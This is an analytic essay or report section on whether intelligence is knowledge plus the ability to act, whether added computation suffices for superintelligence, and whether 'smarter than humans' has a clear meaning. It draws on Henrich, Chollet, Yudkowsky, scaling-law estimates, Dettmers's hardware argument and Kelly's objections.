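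The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to what they learn from one another. Much of his evidence comes from explorers who lost contact with their own societies. In the 1840s, ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and more than a hundred men died there or while trying to walk out. Inuit families, who had lived in the region for generations, knew how to find seals' breathing holes, make harpoons from local materials and build with snow.

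In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside Cooper Creek in Australia while eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

These men had normal human brains, European equipment and strong reasons to think hard, but they lacked local knowledge. The Arctic case has another possible explanation, since the land may not have had enough food for a hundred sick sailors. That explanation is weaker for the Australian case, which involved only three men at the end, although they were already weak from their journey.

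Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, summarises Henrich as concluding that the unit of adaptive intelligence is a "collective brain", not an individual mind. Faithful copying lets each generation start with the techniques of the last. This explains why the explorers' intelligence was not enough, but it doesn't rule out a mind that could have worked out the techniques in time. Somebody discovered each technique, usually by improving on earlier ones, and a much faster thinker might need fewer generations.

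### Intelligence as specific to a niche

Barack and Jaegle (2022) go further in *Extended Intelligence*. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, never to the individual alone. That context may include other people, language and technology. They compare this to a circuit made of a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb only when all three parts are present. Similarly, an agent generally performs worse if its context changes.

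They conclude that intelligence is limited to particular contexts and tasks, and that there may be no common scale for comparing agents adapted to different niches. If so, it may not make sense to ask whether a machine is more intelligent than a human.

The battery example doesn't establish that much. Barack and Jaegle say that a battery alone is disposed to produce current. An engineer can put two batteries in the same circuit and see which gives the brighter light. Similarly, a human and a machine can work in the same clinic and have their results compared. The comparison holds only for that clinic, but it can be repeated in many others.

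Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, defines intelligence biologically as the ability to survive, so every living species is intelligent enough for its niche. Things matter to an organism because it depends on its surroundings to stay alive. In his view, a machine with no such dependence is a tool, and its intelligence belongs to the people who made it. This definition cannot rank a bacterium below a person, since both survive. It also gives little help in predicting what a machine can do, because a tool that designs a drug has the same effect on patients whether the intelligence is attributed to the tool or to its makers.

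### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet used similar ideas to argue against Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky quoted the essay at length and answered it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

Chollet objected to treating intelligence as a "brain in jar" that engineers can improve without changing its situation. A human brain is adapted to a body with hands and forward-looking eyes, so it might not survive more than a few days in an octopus's body. Children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language. People with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world or solve problems in proportion to their scores. He argued that most human intelligence is in books, tools and institutions,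 and compared a better brain in the same surroundings to a faster conveyor belt in an otherwise unchanged factory.

He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method of solving problems beats chance on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered with an old rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) on the next toss, which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. If every sequence of tosses were equally likely, the rule would do no better than always answering 50%. But real coins have stable biases, and the rule's predictions approach a coin's actual bias as tosses accumulate. A method can therefore be general enough for the real world without working in every conceivable world.

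Yudkowsky responded to the octopus example by accepting that a mind needs some experience of a new body but denying that it must need a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go after playing against itself for three days. He responded to the argument about IQ by pointing out that even Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average. The narrow range of human brains is a poor guide to minds outside it, just as the cleverest chimpanzee is a poor guide to whether humans can reach the Moon.

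Yudkowsky makes the stronger case about the theorem and about IQ, but his Go example is weaker. AlphaGo Zero had the complete rules, so it could generate as much perfectly accurate experience as it needed, which nobody can yet do for medicine or politics. He also cites Kasparov's win against thousands of people coordinating their moves online as evidence that human minds combine inefficiently. That is true, but Kasparov had learned from generations of recorded games, as Henrich would expect.

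### Physical AI

Some engineers have made action in the world part of their goal. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines its subject as systems that "perceive, model, and act upon the physical world through continuous feedback". The feedback distinguishes such a system from one that only gives advice. A robot that starts to drop a glass has to notice and tighten its grip before the glass falls. The monograph's ultimate aim is "Physical AGI", so it treats general intelligence in the physical world as something digital systems lack.

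Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks even human-level intelligence requires learning from the world. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports his argument that language models succeeded because "language is easy". Language models pass the bar exam, but homes still have no general-purpose robots. He wants systems to learn from video how to predict the consequences of their actions. At the same meeting, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defined AGI as having all the *cognitive* capabilities of humans, which excludes physical abilities and legal permissions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years.

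LeCun's argument is about where knowledge comes from, which is separate from whether a system can act. A system trained on millions of hours of surgical video might know a great deal about the physical world but still be unable to hold a scalpel.

### Three meanings of "plus"

"Knowledge plus the ability to act" could mean that the two add together, that they multiply, or that the scarcer one sets the limit. Suppose a system has knowledge of 0.5 and an ability to act of 0.1, and further training raises its knowledge to 1.0. Its intelligence rises from 0.6 to 1.1 if the two add, rises from 0.05 to 0.1 if they multiply, and stays at 0.1 if the scarcer one sets the limit. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has a scale for either quantity.

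| Meaning of "plus" | Before training | After training | If the ability to act also rises to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If intelligence is the sum of knowledge and the ability to act, training makes the system almost twice as intelligent, and if it is their product, exactly twice. If it is the minimum of the two, training doesn't make the system more intelligent until someone improves its ability to act.

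Chollet's 2017 argument requires the result to depend on the minimum of brain and environment, because he claimed that our environment, not our brain, is the current bottleneck. If the two multiplied, a brain twice as good would still double the result, and speeding up the conveyor belt in his factory analogy would always increase output. Barack and Jaegle's circuit fits either a minimum or a product, because even the strongest battery lights nothing without a wire. Henrich's explorers also rule out a simple sum, in which their ships and guns would still have counted while they starved for lack of knowledge.

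Lenat and Feigenbaum's argument is closer to a sum, because more knowledge makes up for less search, though only once a system knows enough to state the problem. Ackerman's surgeon similarly makes up for slower reasoning with greater knowledge. However, search, reasoning and knowledge are all mental resources, and showing that one can replace another doesn't show that any of them can replace the ability to act in the world. Wechsler joined acting, thinking and dealing with the environment with "and", which is compatible with all three meanings.

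The sum and the minimum both depend on the choice of units. If the scale for the ability to act used numbers ten times as large, the same system would score 1.0 instead of 0.1, and training would raise the minimum from 0.5 to 1.0. The product avoids part of this problem, because changing the units multiplies every system's score by the same amount and so doesn't change how the systems rank.

The right combination of knowledge and ability to act also depends on the task, so a single formula for all tasks would hide differences between them. A system that proves theorems acts only by writing, so its ability to act rarely limits it, while a surgical robot needs dexterity as well as knowledge.

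The last column of the table shows why Yudkowsky and Chollet reached different conclusions. Chollet held the environment fixed, while Yudkowsky expected a capable mind to change it, for example by making money on the stock market or designing its own biological machinery. If knowledge raises the ability to act, even the minimum goes up. How far this happens with real robots and real attempts at persuasion is an empirical question.

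### The objection that stored knowledge can hide a lack of intelligence

Chollet himself later gave the best-known argument against counting knowledge as intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The measure accounts for the range of tasks the system faces, how far they differ from what it has met before, what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. If two systems reach the same level on equally unfamiliar tasks, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent.

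Chollet's reason is that developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and could have used the same learning ability to acquire many other skills. A chess program may have no such ability. The intelligence behind it belongs to the programmers, and Chollet thinks people who credit the program confuse a process with its product.

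He designed a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test this ability. Each puzzle is meant to require only basic ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects and counting. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the best entry in a 2025 competition on the second version of ARC reached 24%, although people find the puzzles easy. It concludes that a system can beat educated adults at tasks that need knowledge while doing very badly at new reasoning.

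That gap has since narrowed, and later models have scored well above 24% on the second version. A high score doesn't necessarily satisfy Chollet's definition, because developers might also have achieved it by giving the system extensive knowledge or practice. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in cost by a factor of more than a thousand, but Chollet's definition concerns efficiency in the use of knowledge and practice.

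Defenders of the knowledge view can accept Chollet's distinction and still say that he has left something out. A fast learner who doesn't yet know surgery can't help a patient whose appendix is about to burst. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, similarly argues that efficiency in acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence, but that the everyday idea probably doesn't reduce to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that Chollet's approach risks measuring aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

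Lenat and Feigenbaum suggest another reply, that learning speed depends on knowledge. Someone who knows Spanish learns Italian faster than someone who knows only Japanese. Chollet can correct for such advantages when he knows what they are, which is why ARC relies on ideas that nearly everyone has. But it's hard to say what a model trained on much of the internet has already learned.

### The objection that tools would make a mind cleverer

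If the ability to act is part of intelligence, a system should become more intelligent when someone gives it a robot or a bank account. Most people would say instead that the same mind now has more power. Stalin, whom the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses as an example in the debate over power, could act through millions of people, but nobody thinks each new subordinate made him more intelligent.

Barack and Jaegle would accept the odd result. On their account, intelligence belongs to the whole system rather than the mind alone, and a mind with a robot is a different system from a mind without one. This is consistent, but it means giving up the ordinary question of how intelligent the mind is.

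A better reply separates having a tool from knowing how to use it. A car does not help someone who can't drive, and a bank account does not help someone who can't tell a good investment from a fraud. The definition could count skill in using the available means, but not the means themselves. Utah's permission to prescribe would then not make software more intelligent, but learning to detect an enlarged liver by touch would. Sternberg's definition also counts skill in getting better means, such as persuading a bank to open an account.

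Once the definition leaves out the means, the "ability to act" is mostly practical skill, which is itself a kind of knowledge. The definition then comes close to the ability to achieve goals with given means, and the two views differ mainly in emphasis. The view stays distinct only if it counts the means as part of intelligence, as Barack and Jaegle do.

Bruiger points out a different danger, that people observe successful behaviour, name it "intelligence" and then cite intelligence as the cause. He compares this to Molière's joke about explaining a sleeping potion's effect by its "dormitive principle". The risk is greatest for definitions that, like Wechsler's, include dealing effectively with the environment. To avoid it, a researcher has to measure a system's knowledge and skills separately, before seeing whether it succeeds.

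### What the definition gains

With those measurements, the definition is a better guide to what a system will do than learning efficiency alone. Suppose two hospitals buy the same AI model. One lets it order tests and see the results, and the other only lets it answer questions. The model learns equally fast in both, but it will catch more of its own mistakes in the first hospital, where test results can contradict its diagnosis. Anyone forecasting its effect on patients needs to know about this access, whether or not they count it as part of intelligence.

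Superintelligence is still a coherent concept under this definition, unless Barack and Jaegle are right that different agents have no common measure. A system could know more than humans and act more skilfully than they do in virtually every domain. The definition does not rule out such a system, and mainly affects whether compute alone would be enough to produce one. More compute can extract more from existing data, and it can produce new data in a game with known rules. But it does not provide a medical licence, a physical body or the result of a drug trial that nobody has run.

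In a 1987 discussion of parallel computing, Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that a million people working on a cure for cancer would not find one in a fraction of a second, because each experiment takes months or years, only a few are worth doing at any time, and their results determine which to do next. A faster machine might choose better experiments and so need fewer, but it would still have to wait for the results.

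## The view that more computation is enough for superintelligence

People who expect more computation to produce superintelligence can mean three things. The simplest claim is that today's methods will get there with more compute and data. A broader claim is that extra compute will also let systems generate their own training material through self-play, simulation and reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial, error and reward. Others think enough fast copies of a human-level system would amount to superintelligence, without anyone having to build a mind better than a human one.

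The best-known statement of the general idea is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton argued that researchers build in their own knowledge because the compute available to them seems fixed, but compute keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it eventually outperform the others. Neural networks outperformed Cyc's hand-written rules in this way. But Sutton was comparing methods, and he did not say that any existing method would reach superintelligence. In a 2025 essay with David Silver, he argued that agents should learn mainly from their own experience, which is closer to the claim about self-generated data.

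Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", and he counted data among those resources. A logarithm rises by the same amount each time its input grows tenfold. Raising spending from $1 billion to $10 billion would therefore add only as much intelligence as raising it from $100 million to $1 billion. Altman thinks the spending is still worthwhile because economic value grows faster than exponentially as intelligence rises in equal steps.

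Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024) that models would be able to do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027. GPT-4 used roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2 had four years earlier, and better algorithms made that compute 10 to 100 times more effective. He compared the improvement to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. By the end of 2027, he expected 100 to 1,000 times more compute and algorithms about 100 times better, for a combined gain of 10,000 to 100,000 times. He used the higher figure to predict another jump of the same size, and wrote that this required only believing in "straight lines on a graph". However, the lines show compute, and he describes the models' ability through the comparison to school ages, an analogy he himself calls highly imperfect.

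### Scaling laws

The best evidence for these forecasts comes from scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data or compute. A language model learns by predicting the next word or word fragment in a text, and the lower the probability it gave the correct one, the larger its error. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that this error fell as compute increased, in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05.

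Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

| Compute | Error remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 71% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

Each tenfold increase removes a similar but slowly shrinking amount of error, so Altman's logarithm is a fair summary of this range.

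The 2020 exponent has mostly been superseded. In 2022, DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Its Chinchilla model outperformed an earlier DeepMind model four times its size, after training on more than four times as much text with about the same compute. Aschenbrenner counts this discovery as at least a threefold gain in efficiency. DeepMind's formula also included a minimum error that no model can get below, because nobody can predict text perfectly. By the 2022 fit, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the error above this minimum. Models therefore approach the minimum faster than the 2020 exponent suggests.

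Genewein and colleagues report that scaling laws have predicted performance well over a limited range, but that simple ones sometimes fail. A formula fitted to existing models cannot show that the trend will continue for models a million times larger.

### Why lower error does not tell us which abilities appear

Prediction error is an average over all kinds of text, so it can hide important abilities. Suppose a model's average error is 2 units per word, but its error is 5 on the one word in 10,000 that is the answer to a sum. If the model learned to do those sums perfectly, its average error would fall by only 0.0005. An improvement that small could come from learning arithmetic or from slightly better guesses about punctuation.

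Steady progress can also look sudden. If a calculation has 20 steps and the model gets each step right 70% of the time, it almost never gets the final answer right. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Someone who checks only final answers will see the ability appear suddenly. Genewein and colleagues note that at least some apparent jumps in ability may be measurement artefacts of this kind. This helps explain jumps after they happen, but to predict one, a forecaster still needs to know how many steps a task has and how reliable each step will become.

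A model's abilities also depend on the software around it. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) describes a small open model that at first solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The model could not copy function names accurately, so its commands failed. When he added software that looked up the closest existing name, the model solved 7%. Making sure that each command ended with the right tag raised this to 14%, and further changes raised it to 24%, close to the 25% that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at the time. The first two fixes needed no extra training.

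Aschenbrenner calls such fixes "unhobbling" and counts them separately from effective compute. They support his view that models have abilities they can't yet use. They also show that the small model needed someone to read its failed attempts and find what was going wrong, rather than more compute.

### What effective compute includes

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three trends. Each year, compute per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same results to about a third. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. If the trends lasted ten years, hardware improvements would contribute a factor of about 58, spending about 9,500, and algorithms about 59,000.

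| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 1.5 | 58 |
| More spending | 2.5 | 9,500 |
| Better algorithms | 3 | 59,000 |
| All three | 11.25 | 32 billion |

Better algorithms contribute the most to growth in effective compute, and better hardware contributes by far the least. Some newer estimates cited by Genewein and colleagues put algorithmic progress at sixfold a year, which would double the total yearly growth to a factor of 22.5. A forecast based on effective compute therefore depends largely on researchers, human or artificial, continuing to have good ideas. Even if the forecast is correct, it doesn't show that more computation with the same method is enough for superintelligence.

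The spending trend can't last ten years. To keep up with it, a company that spends $10 billion on hardware this year would have to spend about $95 trillion in the tenth year, close to the annual output of the world economy. Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider the case where spending doesn't grow. By their cautious estimate, the cost of a given AI task would still fall by a factor of four each year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This would make existing abilities very cheap, but it wouldn't guarantee new ones.

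Algorithms matter because the computation needed to solve many problems by brute force grows faster than computing power can. A machine just fast enough to find the shortest route through 20 cities by checking every route would have to be about 200,000 times faster to do the same for 24 cities, and 5 million times faster for 25. Programs that use good shortcuts can find nearly the best route through many thousands of cities. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in virtually every domain except toy problems, and fails even in chess. This is a problem for one reading of Sutton, in which intelligence is a kind of search and more compute should therefore mean more intelligence. Successful programs search selectively, for example by estimating how good a position is without playing out the rest of the game. Lenat and Feigenbaum made much the same argument for knowledge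 in 1987, although today's programs learn most of their shortcuts instead of getting them from an expert.

### Running a model for longer

Developers can also use more compute when a model answers a question. The model might write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and choose the best. If it solves a certain problem in 1% of attempts, then 100 independent attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help only if the model has some chance of success on each one and there is a way to identify a correct solution, such as a program that checks proofs.

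The returns to running a model longer also diminish. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of Chollet's ARC puzzles and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. The extra compute roughly halved its mistakes. That is far less than the millionfold increase needed to halve prediction error under the 2020 law. But the two errors measure different things, so the comparison shows only that the compute needed for improvement depends heavily on the task.

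Falling prices partly make up for diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen five to ten times a year since 2023, and another of 13 times. If the price fell ten times a year, a run that needs 172 times as much compute would cost what the ordinary run costs today after about two years and three months. Some of the fall comes from competition between companies, so the underlying computation is getting cheaper more slowly than the prices suggest.

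Long and expensive runs have produced some of AI's most impressive results. Genewein and colleagues list an OpenAI proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also mention AI agents that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In both cases a computer can check much of the work by verifying the proof or running the program. Running a model longer may help less with problems whose answers are hard to check, such as whether a new school policy will work.

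### Systems that generate their own training data

The original method trains a large network to predict human text. Few researchers now claim that this method needs only more compute, and Genewein and colleagues say many people agree it cannot reach AGI just by getting bigger. Even Aschenbrenner expected progress to level off without something new, because suitable text is running out. Over the past year, reinforcement learning on artificial tasks and other later stages of training have begun to use at least as much compute as text prediction.

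A system can turn compute into training data by working longer on a problem and then training on the result. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, used its network's first guesses to guide a search for better moves. It then trained the network to pick those moves without searching, which improved the next search. A language model can similarly attempt a proof many times and train on the attempts that work. Compute used this way produces lasting improvements, whereas a longer run on its own improves only one answer.

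Dettmers's later work on coding agents shows how little compute this can take. He and his colleagues gave a model working code, pointed it to a randomly chosen function and told it there was a bug nearby. The model usually found something to improve even though the code worked. They then had it write a bug report about its change and attempt the fix again from that report. They checked only whether lines in the two versions partly matched and ran no tests, so some of the training data was wrong. Generating 7,000 examples took the equivalent of one graphics chip running for 19 days, and a smaller model trained on them became as good as the one that had produced them. With enough data, it did better than the larger model on the private code used for training. Dettmers attributes this to the larger model never having seen that code, so the gain came from outside information as well as compute.

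A system can keep improving beyond human level only if something can tell its better results from its worse ones. The rules do this in games, and proof checkers do it in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues say that judging general intelligence above the human level quickly and reliably is an unsolved problem, which could stall self-improvement. Using one AI system to judge another may help, but then the improvement is only as reliable as the judge. The claim that self-generated data is enough is therefore strongest for mathematics and programming. How far it extends to medicine or politics depends on how well simulation can replace information from the world.

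### Many fast copies of a human-level system

The argument from copies does not depend on whether compute can make a single model much more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today. They find it hard to argue that this would not amount to superintelligence, even if each system stayed at human level. For them, the main question is whether resources can keep growing long enough to run so many systems.

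This view's own standard is tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Thirty thousand experts would put in 300,000 years of work in that time. A million copies of an AI working at 100 times human speed would do as much in just over a day.

But the amount of work is a poor measure of what a group can achieve. A million people who don't understand quantum mechanics won't produce a new theory of it by working faster, unless they first learn the subject. Copies at exactly the level of the median human might never match a group of experts, though Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to exceed that level at many tasks. Identical copies may also make the same mistakes, which a vote among them would not correct. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether groups of similar models can gain as much from working together as people with different skills do.

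Whether more computation is enough also depends on the definition of superintelligence. Bostrom's 1998 definition covers only single intellects, so it might exclude a billion separate copies. Copies that constantly shared their memories would be harder to exclude. Chalmers would add that speed alone doesn't make any of the copies more intelligent. Both points matter less under a definition based on what the whole group can do.

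In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), Aschenbrenner treats running many copies of an AI as a step towards building a more intelligent one. He estimated that by about 2027 developers might have enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. They could instead run a million copies at 100 times human speed, and he expected that better algorithms would soon allow 100 million at that speed. If these copies worked on AI research, he thought they could make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year or less. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a similar scenario, in which better software makes AI much more capable on existing hardware.

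Aschenbrenner thinks the most important obstacle is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and adding a million times more researchers doesn't add compute. Suppose a project spends half its time waiting for test runs. If the researchers think 100 times faster but the runs take as long as before, the project goes only about twice as fast. Aschenbrenner replies that automated researchers would waste fewer runs. They could check each experiment for bugs, predict many results in advance and test more ideas at small scale. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding mistakes and pointless experiments could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. He therefore expects progress to speed up about tenfold, far less than the millionfold increase in research effort.

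His friend James Bradbury raised what he considers perhaps the most compelling objection. Tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading labs, which have only a few hundred researchers each. The academics have much less compute and cannot see the labs' code, whereas automated researchers inside a lab would have access to its compute and code. But if academics contribute little because they lack compute, a shortage of compute could also hold back automated researchers who have to share a lab's chips.

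Ideas also tend to get harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They reply that a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours by moving chips from other work, and could do so at the same cost after little more than a year of growth in effective compute. This reply is convincing for a single increase in effort. But if each later step also needs many more researchers, the outcome depends on whether the gains from one step are large enough to supply the researchers needed for the next.

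### Dettmers's argument that hardware is nearly exhausted

Tim Dettmers, who became known for making AI models run on cheaper hardware, rejects all of these forecasts. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that people who write about superintelligence treat computation as abstract and forget that it is physical. A chip has to move data to where it does calculations, and the resources this takes rise with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors make calculation more efficient but help much less with moving data, so memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. Designers could easily add more calculating power, but the memory could not supply it with data.

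Dettmers thinks AI chips' performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on improvements that can be made only once, such as faster memory and less precise numbers. Storing a number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data moved, and 4 bits halves it again, but he thinks any further step will involve a trade-off. He expected better ways of connecting chips to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also believes the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is close to the physical optimum.

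His economic argument shares a premise with Altman's, that steady improvement requires exponentially more resources. Dettmers argues that chips used to improve exponentially too, so developers got steady progress for roughly steady increases in cost. Without better chips, costs have to grow exponentially. In December 2025 he predicted that further improvement from scaling would become physically infeasible in one year, perhaps two.

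Even if Dettmers is right about chips, removing the hardware factor from DeepMind's estimate still leaves effective compute growing 7.5 times a year, down from 11.25. The forecast fails only if spending and algorithmic progress slow down as well. Dettmers expects this because he thinks most new ideas in a mature field are refinements of old ones, but his evidence is weaker here than it is for chips. It comes mainly from physics and from attempts to improve one component of the transformer. Algorithms have improved threefold a year over the past decade, which is hard to reconcile with a field that has run out of ideas, though progress could still slow down.

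Dettmers also argues that AGI has to include physical work, since a system that can do everything humans do must be able to handle objects. He expects robots to have little effect because data about the physical world costs too much to collect. Factories already have specialised machines, and he considers most of the remaining tasks, such as folding laundry, not worth automating. This fits poorly with his statement that physical work makes up the largest part of the economy, since builders, plumbers and carers do valuable work outside factories. Including physical work is also a choice of definition. A machine that surpassed every scientist but could not handle objects would not be AGI in his sense, but it would still be extremely important.

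He calls superintelligence a fantasy, arguing that even a very capable system would face the same diminishing returns and could only fill gaps in what people can already do. Diminishing returns are a good argument against an explosion, but they do not show that machines must stop near the human level, because a system can pass any fixed level through small steps if it has the resources to take enough of them.

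### Replies and the record since

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the AI cloud company Together AI, answered the hardware argument a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' computing power, and running models often uses less than 10%. Fu also argues that existing models lag behind what current hardware allows, because developers trained them on older chips and have not yet made full use of the newest ones.

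Using the chips fully would make training at most five times more efficient, which equals about eight months of progress at DeepMind's estimated rate of growth. The low utilization also partly supports Dettmers, because chips often sit idle until data arrives. When Dettmers and Fu debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again stressed the difficulty of moving data, while Fu stressed how much performance developers have yet to use. They can both be right if better software reduces data movement for a few years and physics then limits further reductions.

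Dettmers made the forecast nearly a year ago, so the shorter version is about to expire, while the longer one runs until the end of 2027. Progress has continued so far. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) reports how long a person would need to do the tasks that AI systems can complete.

| Year | System | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
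| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

The 2026 figure is from May, so the length had doubled within a few months of the end of 2025. Together with the mathematical results of 2026, this counts strongly against Dettmers's suggestion that AI might already have reached a plateau. It is weaker evidence about scaling itself, because developers used more compute in these years but also changed how they trained models, let them reason for longer and gave them better tools. Dettmers had allowed for progress from research and software, which the table cannot separate from progress due to scale.

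Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, had described such a change in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could count on a known recipe. He thought that 100 times more scale would make a difference but not transform everything, and that the field was returning to research with much bigger computers. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people. A student who has practised programming for 100 hours may handle an unfamiliar problem better than a model that has trained on almost every problem ever set.

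Sutskever still expected superintelligence, and he thought that systems able to learn as well as people might be five to twenty years away. He disagreed with the advocates of scaling about what is still needed to build it. If he is right, someone has to discover a better way of learning before more compute can have its full effect, and the timing of that discovery is hard to predict by extrapolating from past trends.

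## The view that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning

People often picture an intelligence explosion as a curve of intelligence over time. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that such a curve, however fast it rises, requires a way to rank minds by intelligence. Forecasts based on scaling require one too, because the trend has to reach something that counts as "smarter than humans". Several writers deny that such a ranking exists.

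### Kelly's five claims

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, made five claims against the expectation of superhuman machines.

| Kelly's claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless | Whether the concept is coherent |
| Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not either | What "general" means, and what is possible |
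| Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials | What is possible |
| Intelligence cannot grow without limit | What is possible |
| Intelligence is only one factor in progress | What a superintelligence could achieve |

Kelly thinks people mistakenly imagine intelligence as a single scale, like loudness in decibels, with small animals at the bottom, geniuses at the top and machines about to surpass them. Nobody has a measure that can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, as such a scale would allow. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, although people easily beat squirrels at most other things. Kelly expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind that are "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

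Kelly's other claims do little to support this one. He argues that intelligence must have a limit because temperature and speed are finite, and asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. But a limit can be far above current levels, as the speed of light is far above a cheetah's top speed. Kelly himself says that calculators and search engines exceed us in some dimensions, so we are not at the maximum in those. To ask whether we are at the maximum overall, he needs the single scale that he rejects. His claim about progress, that thinking cannot cure cancer without experiments, would matter just as much if everyone agreed on how to measure intelligence.

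Kelly also predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this with physical work, where after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at everything. This is a prediction about what engineers will build, and it could turn out false. So even on Kelly's account, "smarter than humans" can have a clear meaning, namely being better than us at everything we do.

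### Arbitrary weights and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a more careful version of the objection. They imagine someone calculating a score for general intelligence by listing the types of task, deciding how much each one counts, testing the system on all of them and combining the results, perhaps with a penalty for failing badly at something important. Another list and set of weights would be about as reasonable and give a very different score. For example, it is unclear how much recognising objects in a cluttered room should count compared with solving verbal puzzles, but a score that ignored vision would leave out much of what human brains do. The Legg–Hutter score has the same problem with its choice of reference machine.

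Using humans as the standard doesn't remove the problem, because our abilities are uneven. We learn language easily but reason poorly about abstract propositions and hold very little in working memory. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this pattern "familiar intelligence". They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. If intelligence had one dimension, a single mistake like that would put the system far below us. They note that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a machine's high score on an IQ test is poor evidence that it has the other abilities that may accompany a high score in people.

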